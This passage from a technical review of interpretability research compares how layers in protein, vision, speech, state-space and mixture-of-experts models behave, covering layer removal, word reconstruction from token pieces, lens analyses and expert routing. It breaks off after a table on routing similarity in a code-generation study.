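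A drop in performance after a removal can also mislead, because the later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training and may fail for that reason even if no important information is missing. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested both whether middle layers are dispensable and whether they are interchangeable, using Llama 2 and the encoder BERT-Large. Benchmark scores fell gradually when a group of middle layers was skipped, but soon fell to the level of guessing when each layer in the group was replaced with a copy of the model's centre layer. The middle layers therefore do different work, although the model can manage without some of them. In Llama 2, repeating the centre layer pushed the vectors away from their usual range, whereas skipping layers did not.

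### Skipping layers in seven families of protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest study of layer removal in protein models, covering 26 models from seven families.

| Family | Training objective | Input | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | Masked | Sequence | 8 million to 15 billion |
| Profluent-E1 | Masked | Sequence, with related sequences as context | 150 to 600 million |
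| ESM3 | Masked | Sequence, structure and function | 1.4 billion |
| DPLM | Diffusion | Sequence | 150 million to 3 billion |
| DPLM2 | Diffusion | Sequence and structure | 150 million to 3 billion |
| ProGen2 | Autoregressive | Sequence | Up to 6.4 billion |
| ProGen3 (mixture-of-experts) | Autoregressive | Sequence | 112 million to 3 billion |

Siji and colleagues adapted a test that Csordás and colleagues designed for autoregressive language models. It measures whether a layer's computation on earlier tokens affects later ones. In the ProGen models, they picked a random position in the protein chain and skipped one layer at every position up to it. They then measured how much the vectors at later positions changed in each later layer. Only attention could carry the change to those "future tokens".

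Masked and diffusion models have no future tokens in this sense, because every position can draw on the whole chain. Siji and colleagues masked 15% of the amino acids, randomly chose 20–80% of the masked positions and 20–80% of the unmasked ones, and skipped the layer only at those positions. They used the remaining masked positions in place of future tokens. They tested 40 proteins and recorded the largest change they found, so a low value means that no tested position changed much.

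Skipping a late layer usually had little effect on later computation, whatever the training objective. In ESM2, this pattern was visible at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. At 15 billion, skipping any one of a large share of the layers in the second half had little effect. The pattern also strengthened with size in DPLM and ProGen2. ProGen3 showed the pattern too, but not more strongly in larger models, perhaps because each token uses only some of the model's subnetworks.

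Part of the decline towards the output follows from the design of the test. No attention layer comes after the last layer, so skipping the last layer cannot affect other positions, and skipping a layer just before it has few chances to do so. A late layer could matter greatly for the prediction at its own position and still score close to zero. But this does not explain the whole pattern. Larger models usually have more layers, so a fixed number of weak layers at the end would take up a smaller share of their depth, but the weak region was more prominent in larger ESM2 models.

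All five masked and diffusion families also had a second region of weak effects in the early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers refine features that affect other positions only at a later stage, but they did not test this. The lack of word pieces in proteins cannot fully explain the early region, since the ProGen models also read single amino acids. The training objective, two-way attention and the difference between the two versions of the test are all possible causes.

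### How protein predictions change with depth

Siji and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to each model, using about 435,000 protein sequences, to see how the weak late layers affect the output. In every family, the KL divergence between a layer's prediction and the final one tended to fall with depth. The most likely amino acid often matched the model's final choice from the early layers onwards. They conclude that the top prediction is often settled well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly adjust the probabilities.

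This conclusion fits some models better than others. In the larger ESM2 models, agreement on the top amino acid rose most in the final layers. Agreement is also easier to reach with about 20 amino acids than with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word pieces. KL divergence does not measure how narrow a prediction is, so the results support late refinement in protein models but do not establish late sharpening.

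Siji and colleagues then tested whether the intermediate predictions were useful, with ProteinGym, a benchmark built from 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. For masked and diffusion models, they hid each mutated position $i$ and compared the probabilities that layer $\ell$ gave to the new and the original amino acid:

$$s_\ell = \sum_i \big[\log p_\ell(\text{new}_i) - \log p_\ell(\text{original}_i)\big]$$

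For the ProGen models, each mutation's score came from comparing the likelihoods of the mutated and original sequences. A layer did well if its scores ranked the mutations in nearly the same order as the laboratory measurements.

| Family | How mutation scores changed with depth |
|---|---|
| ESM2 | Small models improved fairly steadily; from 650 million parameters, gains shrank after the middle layers |
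| DPLM and DPLM2 | Scores levelled off slightly at 150 million parameters and more clearly in larger models |
| Profluent-E1 | Most gains came before the last 40% of the layers |
| ProGen2 | The two largest models changed little after the first half |
| ProGen3 | Scores improved more steadily, with a weaker plateau |
| ESM3 | Scores were nearly flat for about 60% of the depth and then rose |

The first half of ESM2's layers added little at any model size, so most of the improvement in its larger models must have come around the middle. These scores come from applying each model's own output head at every layer, so they may underestimate the early layers, as the logit lens may.

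The plateau in the larger models is consistent with the weak effects of skipping their late layers, but it differs from the late decline that Joeres and colleagues found on most whole-protein tasks. Scoring a mutation is close to what these models learned in training, which may be why the last layers do not make the scores worse.

### The late start in ESM3

ESM3 does not fit the usual pattern. Skipping layers in its first half had comparatively little effect, and the layers around mid-depth influenced the output most. A region of weaker influence appeared near the end, but its boundary was less sharp than in the other families.

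ESM3 can take a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or both. Siji and colleagues tested whether its early layers bring the two kinds of input together by running 50 proteins through the model twice, once with only the sequence and once with only the structure. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors for every pair of layers. Similarity was high across a wide range of pairs in the first 60% of the depth. After that it dropped sharply, and only layers at similar depths still had similar vectors.

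The drop comes at about the depth where the mutation scores begin to rise. Siji and colleagues therefore propose that ESM3 first aligns sequence with structure and does most of its task-related computation afterwards. DPLM2 also handles both sequence and structure but has no such break. It began as a trained sequence model and uses one output head for both, whereas ESM3 has a separate head for each.

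The similarity might also be high because the early layers give every protein much the same vector, which would make the sequence and structure versions look alike without any real alignment. This would also fit the flat mutation scores. Comparing one protein's sequence vectors with another's structure vectors would help distinguish the two explanations. Only one size of ESM3 is publicly available, so nobody outside its developer can check whether the late start changes with scale.

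ESM3's early layers also had weak effects when the model received the structure, or both the structure and the sequence, so its unusual profile does not depend on using the sequence alone. With the same inputs, DPLM2's early and middle layers had strong effects, which dropped sharply in the late layers.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers also tolerate the removal of some layers, but how many depends heavily on the model. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) removed single layers from supervised models with up to 632 million parameters. Removing any one layer except the first did not substantially reduce accuracy. As the researchers removed more layers at random, always keeping the first, accuracy fell gradually. Larger models tolerated more removals, while models trained on more images tolerated fewer,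 perhaps because they made fuller use of their layers.

*Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (Viespoli and Nanni, 2026) removed the layers that changed the direction of their input least, as measured on 512 images. It then tested the shortened models on ImageNet without retraining. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Layers | Intact | About a tenth removed | About a fifth removed | About a third removed |
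|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 81.1% |
| DeiT-Base | 12 | 81.8% | 81.4% | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 80.3% | 73.2% | 59.6% | 3.3% |

DeiT-Base and ViT-Base have the same architecture, so the large gap between them must come from training. ViT-Base was trained on a larger image collection before its final training on ImageNet, while DeiT-Base used only ImageNet, with heavily altered copies of the images. This agrees with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' finding that models trained on more images tolerate fewer layer removals. A residual stream makes it possible to bypass a layer but does not guarantee that the model will still work.

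ViT-Base lost seven percentage points when a single layer was removed, more than the earlier study suggests. The choice of layer explains some of this. When Viespoli and Nanni ranked the layers using a different set of images and removed the layer ranked first for removal, the model lost only about four points. Ranking layers by similarity does not always find the most dispensable one, so it can overstate how much a model needs its layers.

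They also compared plain removal with TOAST, a method that replaces a run of neighbouring layers with one fitted linear map. Without 16 of DINOv2's 40 layers, accuracy was 65.1% after plain removal and up to 74.4% with TOAST, so a linear map can apparently make up for some of the lost layers, at least in this model. In DeiT-Base, plain removal did better (72.2% against 58.8% with four layers removed), but the two methods removed different layers, so this result is weak evidence about the linear map itself.

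Removing half of a layer can do more harm than removing all of it. DINOv2 kept 98.4% of its original accuracy without ten whole layers, but only 83.7% without ten attention components and 89.5% without ten MLPs. This is possibly because the remaining half still adds its update to the residual stream, now calculated from unfamiliar input. In the models Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested, however, removing a component did less damage than removing the whole layer. The DINOv2 tests also removed components at different depths, which may explain some of the difference.

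Training a new classifier on a shortened model's output makes the model look more robust. With a new classifier, DINOv2 typically kept 98% of its accuracy on 12 other image collections, even after half of its attention and MLP components were removed. The output therefore still contains useful information, but the original classifier may not have been able to use it. DINOv3 was more fragile, and its accuracy fell significantly in every configuration that Viespoli and Nanni tested for significance. They suggest that DINOv3 has little spare capacity because its developers trained it to imitate a much larger model, but they tested only one model trained this way.

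### Mamba, RWKV and hybrid models

*Mamba-Shedder* (Muñoz, Yuan and Jain, 2025) compared removing whole blocks from state-space models with removing only the modules that maintain the recurrent state. At each step, the method removed the block or module whose absence least harmed the model's predictions on a sample of text. The table gives average accuracy on seven language tasks, without retraining.

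| Model | Intact | 7 blocks removed | 14 blocks removed | 16 state-space modules removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters, 64 blocks | 59.9% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion parameters, 64 blocks | 60.2% | 56.2% | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), 2.7 billion parameters, 54 layers | 67.2% | 60.5% | 52.9% | 66.4% |

Removing the recurrent state from a quarter of Mamba-2's blocks barely reduced its performance. Those blocks could still process each token and, through a short convolution, its close neighbours. The original Mamba performed worse without 16 of its recurrent-state modules than without 14 whole blocks. Both models trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text collection, so the design of the block probably explains much of the difference.

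Some tasks suffer severe losses that don't show in the averages. When Muñoz and colleagues removed 24 modules from Mamba-2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending, hardly changed (66.6% to 65.8%). On LAMBADA, where predicting the last word of a passage requires its wider context, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 43.4%. The missing modules mattered for carrying information between distant parts of a text, which some tasks hardly test.

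With further training, the remaining layers can also learn to compensate for removed ones. Hymba, a hybrid that runs attention and state-space components side by side, fell from 63.8% to 61.7% on five tasks when 7 of its 32 blocks were removed. Two passes of further training on a set of instructions brought it back to 63.7%. This recovery doesn't show that the removed blocks had contributed nothing.

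In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba and the recurrent model RWKV-5 with transformers by removing the layers that changed their input's direction least. They report that after losing a quarter of its layers, Mamba kept 90.4% of its average score, and RWKV 73.2%. These figures make the models look too robust, because even the intact models scored close to chance on some of the 13 tests, and removing layers cannot lower such scores much. The intact Mamba scored 26.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

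Accuracy above chance is easier to interpret than raw accuracy. The table reports it for HellaSwag, where guessing is right a quarter of the time, and for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question.

| Model | Share removed | Average score kept | HellaSwag accuracy above chance kept | PIQA accuracy above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 25% | 90% | 74% | 74% |
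| RWKV-5, 7 billion parameters | 25% | 73% | 36% | 56% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 27% | 86% | 61% | 59% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 25% | 92% | 84% | 79% |

On these two tests, Mamba lies between the two Llama 2 models, and RWKV does worst. The models differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't show which architecture best tolerates layer removal. It does show that a model doesn't need attention to tolerate missing layers. Multiple-choice tests can also miss a collapse in writing ability. The smaller Llama 2 model's score for summarising news articles dropped from 19.4 to 0.7, while Mamba's fell only from 15.0 to 14.0.

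### Sensitive ends and a robust middle

Tolerance for losing some middle layers appears in more kinds of model than sensitivity to losing layers at both ends. The evidence for sensitivity at the ends is stronger for the first layer, which matters in vision transformers as well as in deletion tests on decoder-only models. Vision transformers have no word pieces to join, so they must need the first layer for another reason. It may convert the raw input into the form that all later layers use, as Lad and colleagues argue for language models. Masked and diffusion protein models complicate this explanation because some of their layers close to the input have little influence.

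The last layer's importance seems to depend more on the model. When Men and colleagues removed it from Llama 2, perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, rose from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its attention component had almost no effect (7.65), while removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.4. They infer that this MLP works as part of the output classifier. The vision transformers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested were not as sensitive to losing their last layer, although their output was also a choice among a thousand classes.

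The later layers in those vision transformers do have a recognisable task, which is mainly to gather the information used for classification. The models add a special token to the image patches and predict the class from its final vector. In the later layers, this token's vector changed rapidly while the patches' vectors changed little. Blocking attention between patches in the first layers significantly reduced accuracy, but blocking it in the last layers had relatively little effect, so exchanging information between parts of the image matters most early on.

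The evidence for text encoders covers only the middle layers. Sun and colleagues always kept the same number of layers at each end of BERT-Large, so their results cannot show whether the ends are more sensitive. In their main experiments, they also fine-tuned BERT after each change, so it could adapt. In a further test, they froze the encoder and trained only a new output layer. Even then, BERT sometimes did better than the intact model when its middle layers ran in parallel, with their averaged output passing through them three times. The exact order of BERT's middle layers thus seems to matter little for these tasks.

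The location of the dispensable layers also varies. In the smaller Llama 2 model, Men and colleagues removed nine layers from the last third but kept the final two. In DeiT-Base, the four layers that changed their input least were the second, third, ninth and eleventh in Viespoli and Nanni's numbering, so they were as much towards the ends as in the middle. Men and colleagues report how many layers they removed from Mamba and RWKV, but not which ones. The tests on state-space models therefore show that some layers are dispensable, but not whether those layers lie in the middle.

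Men and colleagues offer an architectural reason why deeper layers should be easier to remove. Many models, including Llama 2, Mamba and RWKV, normalise the stream before each layer reads it but leave the stream itself unnormalised. In an untrained model of this kind, the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of depth, while each layer adds an update of about constant length. If the update is at right angles to the stream, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is

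$$\cos(x_\ell, x_{\ell+1}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell+1}}$$

This gives 0.89 at layer 4 and 0.99 at layer 36, so deeper layers change the stream's direction less even before training. The argument fits the weak effect of late layers in many models, but it predicts that the last layer should be the easiest to remove, which is wrong for Llama 2. It also cannot explain why ViT-Base's accuracy collapses when four layers are removed, while DeiT-Base, with the same architecture, still classifies 72% of images correctly.

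## What the first and last layers do: tracing mechanisms outside decoder-only transformers

Removing a layer shows whether a model depends on it, but not what the layer does. To find that out, researchers copy, block or replace values inside the network and trace the effect on the output. They have done this most thoroughly for detokenization in decoder-only transformers, and that work provides a standard for judging the early layers of other networks. The evidence on last layers is thinner and comes mostly from lenses and similarity measures.

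### How a transformer rebuilds a split word

Busigin and Pinter split English words that a tokenizer stores whole, for example turning "error" into "err" and "or". They then compared the model's vector for the last piece with its vector for the intact word at the second-to-last layer. When the two vectors were more similar, the model was more likely to predict the same next token for the split word as for the intact one. Llama2-7B's top predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

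Comparing words that share one piece helps distinguish what attention and the MLP each contribute. Llama2-7B rebuilds "poor" from "po" and "or", but largely fails to rebuild "error" from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must reach that piece from the one before it, through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from successful runs into failed ones closed 53% of the gap in similarity. Other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", share their first piece and differ in the last. For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%.

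Attention therefore passes on information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with information about the local piece. The signal from attention is weak, since the three heads that carry most of it write vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the whole word's embedding. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up or down, the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly, without the jump one would expect if the MLP looked up stored whole words.

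When the same intervention was applied to ordinary word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Layer 1 thus also carries context between whole words, but that context affects the result much less.

The table gives the layer, counted from zero, by which the last piece's residual stream held enough information to close 80% of the gap.

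| Model | Position encoding | Layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

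Busigin and Pinter place detokenization in the first 6–30% of layers. That range fits two-piece words, but for four-piece words, detokenization in BLOOM continues past the middle of the network. BLOOM's position encoding, ALiBi, lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens.

The number of layers a model needs to rebuild a word from its pieces is more closely related to its position encoding than to its size. The larger Pythia model has 17 times as many parameters as the smaller one but needs the same number of layers. Size may still matter, since the larger OPT model needs three more layers than the smaller one, although the relative depth is almost the same in both. Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention heads with access to relative position can find the preceding piece in one step, but they have not tested this. Their method leaves out rare words and names with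 no single-token form, which are the words that most need rebuilding.

### Joining pieces and mixing neighbours

GPT-2's weights support this account without any input text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, wrote the score that determines how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ in the first layer as

$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top + b\,x_j^\top, \qquad x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

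Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding, $p_i$ is the embedding of its position, and $\sigma_i$ is a scale factor from normalisation. $W$ and $b$ come from the weights of one attention head. Multiplying this out gives six terms, which separate the effects of token identity from those of position.

The position terms favour nearby tokens, and the term that compares two tokens favours pairs that belong together. For the piece "iens", two heads give their highest score to "sap", which completes "sapiens". One of these heads also links whole words into names, giving high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" when the current token is "Jackson". These scores show only where the first layer attends. In two larger GPT-2 models, Busigin and Pinter found that a two-piece word was not mostly rebuilt until layer 7.

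Because of this overlap, claims about early layers in other networks need to distinguish word assembly from local mixing. Word assembly turns fragments into a representation of the word they spell, while local mixing makes the vector at one position depend on neighbouring positions. Word assembly requires fragmented input, so of the two, only local mixing could be universal.

### Mamba's short convolution

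Mamba's short convolution combines each token with the three before it, and the recurrent state then carries information over longer distances. Two successive convolutions can reach six tokens back, which is enough to cover most words that are split into several tokens.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced how a 64-block Mamba model recalls facts. They stopped the tokens of a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", from passing information to later tokens, in ten neighbouring blocks at a time. Doing this in the early blocks or around blocks 43–48 lowered the probability of the right answer. They interpret the early drop as a sign that Mamba gathers the parts of a name there. Within the first half of the model, cutting off only the subject's last token lowered that probability most around blocks 20–21, so the model seems to need the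 complete subject by about a third of the way through.

A patching experiment supports this order. The researchers changed the subject of a prompt, for example from Michael Jordan to Pelé, and then restored the original residual stream at one position and layer. Restoring it at the subject's last token recovered the right answer only up to about block 46. In later blocks, only restoring it at the prompt's last token worked. Pythia-2.8B showed a similar but less sharp division. In transformers, the MLPs' outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, whereas no part of Mamba specialises in this way.

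Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that next-token training causes the shared pattern, because a model that reads from left to right cannot recognise a subject before its last token. Their early-layer result is weaker evidence for word assembly than the experiments on split words. The intervention cut off both the convolution and the recurrent state and affected all later tokens, so it may have removed other local context too.

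Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small networks to recall a value from a list of pairs. After "A 2 C 3 F 9", for instance, the prompt "C" should produce "3". Mamba learned the task when its convolution covered at least two tokens, but failed when it covered only one or was missing. In nine of the ten trained models with more than negligible performance, the first block's convolution carried the key past its value to the next key in the list.

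In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found a related mechanism in Mamba-130M, which was trained on ordinary text. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when "A" appears again. The convolution in layer 17 of 24 merged the two tokens and wrote them to the recurrent state one position after the pair. Mamba's convolutions therefore mix neighbouring tokens in later layers too.

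Mamba can also learn to associate tokens without convolutions. Arora and colleagues trained it without them on a harder recall task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent. Their largest such model still gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4%, using a two-layer mechanism similar to a transformer's. Mamba clearly mixes neighbouring tokens and probably combines the tokens of multi-token names in its early layers, but none of these experiments compares words kept as one token with words split into several.

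### Encoders, proteins, images and speech

In BERT, small groups of words take shape before the sentence as a whole. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used probes that read grammatical links between words from the distances between their vectors. If $S(\ell)$ is the share of correct links using layers up to $\ell$, the average layer at which a structure emerges is

$$E = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)}{S(L) - S(0)}\,\ell$$

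In both BERT-base and BERT-large, this value was lower for subjects, objects and prepositional phrases than for the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. The order held for all four sentence types tested. This is consistent with context widening gradually, but links inside a phrase also tend to be shorter, so distance may explain the order as well as grammar does. Because the probes treat words as units, they do not show how BERT joins word pieces.

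The paper also links when sentence structure emerges in a model to the model's success at matching verbs to their subjects. BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 examples, so its comparison is based on very few errors.

Protein models that read single amino acids can still combine information from neighbouring ones in their early layers. Skipping early layers had weak effects in Siji and colleagues' masked and diffusion models, which suggests that no single early layer is essential for this mixing, although several may contribute to it.

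Image patches need information from one another to represent the correct class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the model's output matrix to each patch's vector, much as the logit lens does for words. In the last layer of one vision transformer, the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of patches. When the researchers set all attention between different patches to zero, the share fell to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. Blocking attention from the patches to the classification token made no difference.

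Such a drastic change also gives later layers unfamiliar input, and it doesn't show at what depth or over what distance the patches exchange information. The earlier result from Bhojanapalli and colleagues helps with depth, since blocking attention between patches did more harm in the first layers than in the last. As for distance, some useful information lies outside the object. When Vilas and colleagues removed the background patches, the share of object patches that identified the class fell from 71.91% to 44.70%.

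Speech offers a closer parallel to detokenization, because a spoken word always spans many input units. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) studied wav2vec 2.0, which turns audio into short frames and passes them through 12 or 24 transformer layers. The shallowest layers mainly represented acoustic features, and deeper ones represented speech sounds (phones), then word identity, then meaning.

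In the 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech, layers 12–18 held the most information about word identity, so words become recognisable around the middle of the network, much later than in most text transformers. The researchers used known word boundaries to average the frames within each word, so they did not test whether the model assembles the word at any one position.

### Better predictions without proof of sharpening

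Few studies of other networks directly measured late sharpening, the narrowing of the output distribution. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied both lenses to three sizes of Mamba and to the recurrent model RWKV-v4. With the tuned lens, perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

This shows that predictions improve, which can happen without sharpening. Suppose an early layer gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9, and a later layer gives each 0.5. Perplexity on that token falls from 10 to 2, but the distribution becomes less sharp. The study therefore supports the view that Mamba and RWKV build predictions gradually, but it doesn't test whether those predictions sharpen in the late layers.

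Lenses can also give misleading results in Mamba's early layers, where they decode the input tokens because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible outputs. Paulo and colleagues attribute Mamba's much higher logit-lens perplexity than RWKV's in early layers to this shared matrix. The two models had similar perplexities in later layers.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied the logit lens to diffusion language models at each layer and generation step, measuring how often the intermediate prediction matched the model's final token. Agreement grew gradually across layers and steps in the smaller models, MDLM and SEDD, but rose abruptly at certain layers in the larger ones, DREAM and LLaDA. This shows when the choice of token forms, but not whether the distribution over tokens narrows. The two groups also differ in more than size, since MDLM and SEDD receive explicit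 information about the noise level and the larger models do not.

Vision transformers likewise show predictions taking shape. Vilas and colleagues scored each patch by the rank of the correct class:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

Ranks are counted from zero, so a score of 1 means that the correct class ranks first. The average score rose with depth in all seven model variants, for both the patches and the classification token. This is not evidence of sharpening, because the correct class can rise in rank while the distribution stays equally wide. It is not reconstruction either, because the representations move towards a class label rather than back towards the patch. The tuned-lens results on protein models in the previous section also leave open whether sharpening occurs.

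### The return towards the input in speech models

Pasad and colleagues compared each transformer layer in wav2vec 2.0 with the sound features that enter the transformer. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in which two sets of vectors correlate most. Similarity fell through the first part of the network and then rose, except in the last two layers. The model learns to tell the true content of a masked stretch of speech from wrong candidates, so its late layers need to recover features of the input.

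The training target affects how strong this return is. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) found the clearest return in models that learn to recover the input features, including wav2vec 2.0 and XLSR-53. It was weaker in HuBERT and WavLM, whose targets come from an intermediate transformer layer. In an untrained model, representations changed little from layer to layer, so architecture alone does not produce the pattern.

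Pasad and colleagues found that when wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned to transcribe speech, the representations in its last few layers no longer became more similar to the input and held more information about word identity. This is strong evidence that the late layers adapt to the required output, because the fine-tuned model starts with the same architecture and weights as the pre-trained one.

Abstract information can also decline near the output in models that are not trained to reconstruct their input. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review, reports that the intermediate layers of the image model SimCLR hold more information about object classes than its final layers. SimCLR learns to give altered versions of an image similar representations, which does not require it to reconstruct the image.

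In a masked model, the correct output is the part of the input that was masked, so preparing the output can bring the representation back towards the input. A decoder-only transformer instead has to move from the current token to the next one. Busigin and Pinter found signs of this shift in all twelve of their language models. Similarity between the vectors for split and intact words predicted behaviour best near the second-to-last layer and much less well at the last. They attribute this drop to preparation for the next token.

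Reconstruction and sharpening can occur together, since a model's representations may return towards the input while its predictions about that input become more certain. The speech studies found reconstruction but did not test for sharpening. Researchers could test for it in wav2vec 2.0 by checking whether the scores for the competing speech segments become more uneven in the last layers.

### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

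Mamba and Pythia may represent similar things between their first and last layers, despite their different components. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for features the two models share. These are small networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a suffix or a topic.

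In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. For every Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature active on the most similar set of tokens. They scored each match by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia.

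The scores themselves are less impressive, ranging only from 0.23 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nagaraj and colleagues chose 0.35 as the threshold for alignment after seeing this range, and they had no chance baseline. The missing baseline matters because the score expected by chance depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33, while rarely active features would score far lower. Pythia's dictionary was also more than twice as large as Mamba's, which gave each Mamba feature more possible matches.

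The study also sampled each model at only one layer, near its midpoint, so even perfect matches would not show that the two models develop features in the same order or that their first and last layers have similar functions.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on order because they trained autoencoders at every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best matches in Mamba. Matching Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random start gave 0.76, and training the autoencoders twice on the same model gave 0.81. Changing the architecture reduced the similarity only slightly more than changing the random start did. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, while more complex features tended to match less well.

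Matched features also lay at similar relative depths. A feature at layer $\ell$ of Pythia's 12 layers most often had its match near layer $2\ell$ of Mamba's 24. For this pair, two Mamba blocks seem to correspond to roughly one transformer layer, which supports comparing the models by relative depth. However, the layer where Wang and colleagues found a feature may be later than the one that first computed it, because a residual stream can carry a feature through many layers.

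## Mixture-of-experts models: routing by depth and the use of late layers

A mixture-of-experts model is sparse, meaning it runs only some of its weights on each token, while a dense model runs all of them. A sparse model could keep the usual order of stages even if its late layers contributed more or less than those of a dense model, so the order of stages and the contribution of late layers need separate evidence. Records of which experts a model uses are mainly evidence of the order, and comparisons of sparse and dense models are evidence of how much the late layers contribute.

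### How a router chooses experts

The parallel MLPs in a sparse layer are called experts. To choose among them, the router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, which gives one score per expert. The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$s = Wh, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is its weight. In the version that Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, the weights are the softmax of the chosen experts' scores. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two, and the token's vector is (2, 1):

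| Expert | Row of the router matrix | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | Not run |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 0 | Not run |

If another context changed the same word's vector to (1, 2), the scores would be 2, 1, 1 and 3, and the router would choose experts 4 and 1. Jaccard similarity compares two choices by dividing the number of experts they share by the number that appear in either. Here it is 1/3.

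In a sparse model, researchers can see from the router's choice of experts which inputs the network treats alike at each layer, without training a probe or choosing labels. Dense models provide no such record, because every token passes through the same MLP. Expert numbers can't be compared across layers, so researchers compare how different inputs are routed within one layer, then see how the result changes with depth.

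Routing records are still only indirect evidence of processing stages. A router reads the residual stream, so its choices partly repeat what other measurements of the stream would show. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that these choices reflect the geometry of the stream's vectors more than expertise in any subject. Training also usually penalises uneven use of experts, and this penalty can send similar tokens to different experts. Finally, *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) notes that a chosen expert may add a vector close to zero.

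### From the token to its context

An early study, *OpenMoE* (2024), reported that a token always goes to the same expert, whatever the context. If that held at every depth, routing would show no stages. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) tested the claim layer by layer in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 40-layer model that runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, to write a sorting function in C many times, and analysed 851 complete programs. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between the sets of experts chosen at matched positions in programs that compiled to different instructions. Two random sets would score about 0.016.

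| Layer | Same token at both positions | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.495 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 34 | 0.483 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

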